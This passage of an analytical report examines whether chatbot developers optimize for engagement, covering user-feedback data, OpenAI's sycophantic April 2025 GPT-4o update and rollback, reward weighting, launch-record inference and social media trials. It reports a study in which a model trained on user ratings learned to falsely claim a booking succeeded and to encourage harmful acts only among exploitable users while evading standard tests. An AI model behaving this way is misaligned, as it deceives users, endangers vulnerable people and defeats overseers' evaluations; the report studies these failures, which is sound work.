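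- It could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is following them.
- It could replace the user's moral judgments with the chatbot's, for example by declaring a partner "toxic".
- It could take over personal decisions, for example by scripting every message in a romance.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

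Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. The share was much lower when users seemed to have acted or made judgments against their own values. Some people had sent a message the chatbot wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

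Users' regret therefore revealed only some of the harm. Most users who had adopted a false belief still believed it, and if surveyed a month later, they might well say they were grateful for the chatbot's help.

The low ratings for regretted actions are less informative than they look, because the researchers identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and the researchers couldn't tell how the user would have rated a different reply. They looked at each conversation in isolation, so they missed any regret that a user expressed in a later one.

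A developer that trained its model directly on these thumbs-ups might make it more willing to confirm whatever users believe. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and can supply the reward signal in training. Theirs had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Although users appear to prefer disempowering replies, choosing the replies this model scored highest did not much raise or lower the rate of such replies on 360 prompts invented to elicit them.

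### Checking what users say

Asking users later helps if the consequences have become visible by then. The man who wrote to his sister will know within a month whether they are speaking. The delay helps much less if the chatbot has also shaped how he interprets what happened. If it persuaded him that his sister was selfish, he may take her silence as proof of it.

Besides asking people for their opinions, researchers can measure their behavior and emotional health. Cheng and colleagues asked participants in the imagined conflicts to write to the other person. Of those who had read critical advice, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic advice. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people liked the warmer chatbots more but ended with no better emotional health.

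An outside measure has to be about something the user cares about. A person who wanted company and got it may reasonably not mind that their score on a depression questionnaire stayed the same. One solution is to ask people for their goals in advance, such as holding a conversation in Spanish by June or being asleep by midnight, and check later whether they achieved them. Users then set the standard themselves, and the chatbot has had less chance to influence it. But people can discover better goals along the way, and this method would count dropping the original goal as a failure.

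Friends and relatives may notice changes that the user doesn't. A user's sister, for example, knows whether the message she received sounded like an apology. But other people have their own interests. A controlling husband might complain that his wife has become difficult since she began asking a chatbot for advice, and his complaint could be a sign that the advice is good.

It may also help to correct misunderstandings before asking people what they want. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, an analyst could disregard a preference based on this mistake. A researcher could tell participants that the chatbot sides with almost everyone, show them a reply that considers the view of the person they quarreled with, and ask again. If they still preferred the sycophantic chatbot,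 it would be harder to argue that they didn't really want it, though the other person might still be worse off.

### Endorsement and the developer's choices

Suppose a chatbot passes all of these checks. A year later, its users say they are glad they used it, they have met the goals they set for themselves, and their families agree. This would be excellent evidence that the users benefited, but the developer could still have chosen the model because it retained users. The two firms that launched Model 2 for different reasons would get the same answers in every user survey.

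A developer can use engagement to decide how much weight to give what users say they want. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a movie recommender that combines predicted engagement with a score for how well each film fits a user's typed request. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt more in control and more satisfied, and engagement did not fall. But the paper notes that platforms typically set the weights on such signals through A/B tests. If a chatbot developer gave users' stated goals whatever weight produced the highest day-30 retention, the chatbot could give people what they asked for and still be optimized for engagement.

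## What reward specifications and launch records can show

A reward specification lists the signals that training rewards and how heavily each one counts. A launch record contains a developer's decision to release or reject a model and the test results it had at the time. Both describe the developer's choice of model, whereas usage logs, trials and surveys describe what happened after that choice.

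Even so, one launch record may not be enough to show a developer's priorities, which are clearest when it has to give up one thing to get another. The two firms that launched Model 2 would have matching records unless someone had written down the reason. Their records differ after the next choice, when one firm launches the more helpful Model 4 and the other launches Model 5, which has higher retention.

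### What the records need to contain

To examine training, an investigator needs the list of reward signals, their weights and a sample of the scores. The weights alone can mislead, because a signal's influence also depends on how much its scores vary between replies.

Suppose a developer gives 90% of the weight to a helpfulness score and 10% to the predicted chance that the user will send another message. The model drafts two replies. One scores 0.72 for helpfulness and 0.2 for continuing, for a weighted total of 0.668. The other scores 0.70 and 0.8, for a total of 0.71, so training favors it. When most drafts are about equally helpful, the continuation score can decide most comparisons between them, even with only a tenth of the weight.

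An investigator with access to the scores could recalculate each reply's total without the engagement signal and count how often a different reply scores highest. The signal hardly matters if the top reply changes for 1% of prompts, but if it changes for 40%, the developer has optimized heavily for engagement, whatever the signal's nominal weight.

For launches, the investigator needs the measures the developer reviewed, any thresholds a model had to meet, and the results for both the released model and the rejected candidates. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former senior technologists at US federal agencies, lists similar gaps in what OpenAI had disclosed about its failed GPT-4o update of April 2025: who authorized the release, which safety metrics OpenAI used, how well a model had to score on them, and which internal reports had described overly agreeable behavior.

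### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Together, the article and OpenAI's own statements give an unusually full account of one launch.

The update made several changes to the model's training, including how it handled memory and more recent information. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

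Engineers produced many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH before the launch. One member said it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the team had only its impressions to weigh against good numbers.

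The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. The messages in that channel would presumably show which account is right.

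OpenAI decided to launch because of what it called "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was giving them a lot of unearned praise. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

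That previous version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in math, science and coding.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. It later promised to treat personality problems in a model as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

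### Whether the update was optimized for engagement

The thumbs-up signal does not show whether OpenAI optimized HH for engagement, because a rating measures approval, not how much someone uses the chatbot. The answer depends on whether OpenAI would still have launched HH if testers had liked its replies just as much but had come back less often than before.

By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track use by the hour, day, week and month, and that this was controversial inside the company at the time. A team that valued return rates and saw them before the launch would probably have hesitated to go ahead if they had fallen sharply.

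But users preferred HH and also returned more often when using it. Their preference alone might have been enough for the launch decision, and OpenAI's phrase "positive signals" could refer to either. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries say how much daily returns increased or how much the increase mattered in the decision. The update probably meets the definition to some degree, since a large enough drop in returns would likely have stopped it, but the evidence doesn't show that a small change would have made any difference.

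The flattery seems to have come from approval ratings. OpenAI's teams examined HH and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. Engagement figures may have helped the model pass the launch review without causing its sycophancy.

OpenAI rolled back the model within days even though testers had come back more often when using it, which suggests that engagement did not override everything else at the company. But the rollback came amid public ridicule, so it isn't strong evidence that OpenAI put user benefit first either. The return to GG is easier to interpret, because the reported reason was the model's abilities.

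Six months later, in October 2025, OpenAI had an explicit engagement target. Turley told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who described his message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. A company can pursue such a target through advertising, lower prices or new features without selecting any model for engagement. But the target makes it more likely that staff compared later models by their effect on daily use, and the launch records for those models would show whether they did.

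### Specifications without an engagement term

A developer may have optimized for engagement even if its reward specification doesn't include session length or return visits, because rewarding approval can produce much the same behavior.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using only simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users who talked with it and rated its replies. After each round of training, the researchers repeated the process with the new version.

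In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when told about the error, so the model learned to say it had made the booking. In another, users told the model they felt an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded replies that encouraged them. The model almost always responded sensibly at first, but it learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

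When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from hints about their character, encourage only them, and give everyone else appropriate advice. This change could be easy to miss in a launch record that reports only averages. If the share of thumbs-ups among those 2% rose from 20% to 80%, the share across all users would rise by just 1.2 points, which would look like a modest improvement.

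Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Adding conventional safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the simulated therapy conversations, though it improved the model's test scores. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking.

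These results come from a very old model and simulated users, in situations that the researchers designed to make ratings exploitable. They show that such a reward can have these effects, but not how often it does in a commercial product. The GPT-4o update, about six months later, was a milder case involving real users.

Williams and colleagues did not measure whether users returned. But Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies more highly and were more inclined to use the chatbot again, so rewarding approval and rewarding return visits may favor some of the same replies. A developer that rewards only approval may also have chosen that reward for its effect on engagement.

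OpenAI may have done something like this. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the company trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. The article says early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the method because the model was so successful with users, although some staff had warned against overusing it. If they judged that success partly by usage, engagement influenced which reward signal OpenAI kept, even though the signal recorded only preferences.

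A developer can also optimize for engagement after training, when it chooses which model to launch. Suppose it trains ten candidates for accuracy alone and launches the one with the highest day-30 retention. If retention among the candidates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above average. Five such launches, each building on the last, would add nearly 8 points. An investigator who read only the reward specification would see that the candidates were trained for accuracy and miss the selection for retention.

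### Inferring priorities from launches

A developer's launch decisions may reveal how it weighs engagement against benefit, even if it never states this. Suppose it compares each candidate with its existing model on day-30 retention and on a survey of endorsed benefit scored from 0 to 100. It adds the two differences, counting each point of retention as w points of benefit, and launches the candidate if the total is above zero.

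| Candidate | Change in retention | Change in endorsed benefit | Decision | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +2 | −1 | Launched | 2w − 1 > 0, so w is above 0.5 |
| Q | +1 | −4 | Rejected | w − 4 < 0, so w is below 4 |
| R | −1 | +3 | Rejected | −w + 3 < 0, so w is above 3 |

A point of retention therefore counts for between 3 and 4 points of benefit. Candidate R is the most revealing, because the developer gave up 3 points of benefit to avoid losing 1 point of retention. The developer also gave some weight to benefit, since it would have launched candidate Q if it had considered only retention. The size of w depends on the scales. If the survey ran from 0 to 10, the same decisions would put w between 0.3 and 0.4.

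Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, developed a method of this kind for public policy and applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican program that gave cash to poor households in an order set by a poverty score. The government had introduced the program in randomly chosen villages first, so the researchers could estimate how much different kinds of households gained from it. They then looked for the values that best explained the order.

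The program gave indigenous households 47% higher priority, but this doesn't show favoritism, because those households also gained much more from the money. Once Björkegren and colleagues accounted for this, the priority order implied that the program valued a given gain to an indigenous household 11.7% less than the same gain to another household. Similarly, a developer that keeps launching models with high retention might be choosing them because they help people more, and an investigator can't tell without knowing how much each model helps.

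The researchers also estimated how much the program valued children's health and schooling relative to household consumption, which is closer to estimating how a chatbot developer weighs user benefit against retention. The estimates were very imprecise, even with data on 6,642 households. The best estimate for health implied that the program placed a negative value on preventing a child's sick day, though the margin of error included positive values. A chatbot developer might make only a few dozen launch decisions a year, so estimates based on those decisions would often have a wide margin of error.

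Launch records are more informative when some candidates do well on one measure and badly on the other. If every model that raised retention also raised benefit in proportion, we couldn't tell from any number of launches how much the developer cared about each. HH has this problem because its ratings and return visits were both good.

The calculation should use the figures the developer had at the time. Even if a later study found that P had raised benefit, the developer would still have launched P expecting a loss. Björkegren and colleagues say the values they infer may differ from the policymaker's own if, for example, the policymaker was mistaken about a policy's effects.

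### Other explanations for the same decisions

The range of 3 to 4 holds only if the developer weighed nothing else. Suppose the developer also counted P's lower running cost as a gain of 2 points of benefit and R's higher running cost as a loss of 4. A developer that gave retention no weight would then score P at +1, Q at −4 and R at −1, and would make the same three decisions. The method of Björkegren and colleagues has the same problem, because it assumes that policymakers place no value on any outcome the analyst leaves out.

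The developer may also require a new model to beat the old one by some margin, because changing models takes work and annoys some users. If an investigator doesn't know the margin, the three decisions are consistent with any w above 1⅓. They would also fit a developer that ignored benefit and launched any model that raised retention by at least 1.5 points. Leaving out the margin could therefore hide a developer that cared only about retention, just as leaving out cost could hide one that didn't care about retention at all.

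Incomplete records can also mislead an investigator. Suppose the developer had also rejected a candidate with 3 more points of retention and 2 fewer of benefit. That would put w below 0.67, which contradicts the finding that it is above 3. An investigator who saw all four decisions would know that something else had affected them, but one who saw only the first three would confidently reach the wrong conclusion. The developer could omit the fourth decision to protect itself, or an engineer might have rejected the candidate after glancing at a dashboard and never recorded it.

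A developer could also give retention a high weight in good faith. It might believe that each point of retention reflects 3.5 points of long-term benefit that its survey misses, perhaps because people forget how often the chatbot has helped them. The developer would still be optimizing for engagement, but its motive would be to benefit users. Other records could provide evidence of the motive, such as whether the developer ever checked that the people who came back because of P were better off, and whether it kept the same weight if they weren't.

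### Internal documents in the social media trials

Lawsuits against social media companies have already brought records like these into court. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M. and awarded her $6 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

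San Mateo Daily Journal's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that YouTube said in its defense that K.G.M. had watched Shorts, its feed of short videos, for about one minute a day on average since the feature began. Over five years, that comes to about 30 hours, which could mean a minute every day or an hour a day for one month and nothing afterward. Neither pattern would show what YouTube had been trying to achieve.

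Internal documents from Meta and YouTube addressed the companies' aims. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that jurors saw a Meta document with the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design* reports that they also saw an early YouTube target for daily watch time, which the company called its "Big Hairy Audacious Goal". University of Sydney's *Meta and Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026) adds that a YouTube memo reportedly named "viewer addiction" as a goal. These documents are evidence of what people at the companies wanted, but by themselves they don't show that anyone kept or rejected a particular feature for its effect on engagement.

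A document from separate litigation against TikTok comes closer. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) reports that TikTok's leadership set "guardrail" metrics for new screen-time management tools. At first, a tool could reduce usage by no more than 5%. Under that rule, TikTok could launch a tool that cut use by 4% but not an equally good one that cut it by 8%. This is the dependence on engagement that the definition requires, even though the tools' stated purpose was to help people use the app less.

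Usage data could not have revealed the rule. Outsiders who saw that TikTok's tools barely reduced screen time might have concluded that the tools were badly designed or that people were happy with the time they spent. A chatbot developer could set a similar limit for its break reminders, and the reminders' small effect on use would be just as hard to interpret.

Chapman and Steinberg also report that Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use its optional break reminders. Without that forecast, the low uptake could have looked like a result Meta hadn't expected. The forecast doesn't show that Meta made the reminders optional because few teenagers would use them.

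Such documents are still a partial record. Chapman and Steinberg describe the evidence from the litigation as emerging and incomplete, and the plaintiffs' lawyers showed jurors the documents that helped their case. A launch rule like TikTok's is stronger evidence than a sentence from one memo, because the rule binds everyone who works on the product, while the sentence may reflect only one employee's enthusiasm.

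Judge Carolyn Kuhl upheld the Los Angeles verdict, finding substantial evidence that YouTube had used "design features that would maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. That finding means only that a jury could reasonably have reached this view. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) asked whether Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors. Jurors could answer yes to all three without deciding whether Meta had chosen any feature for its effect on engagement.
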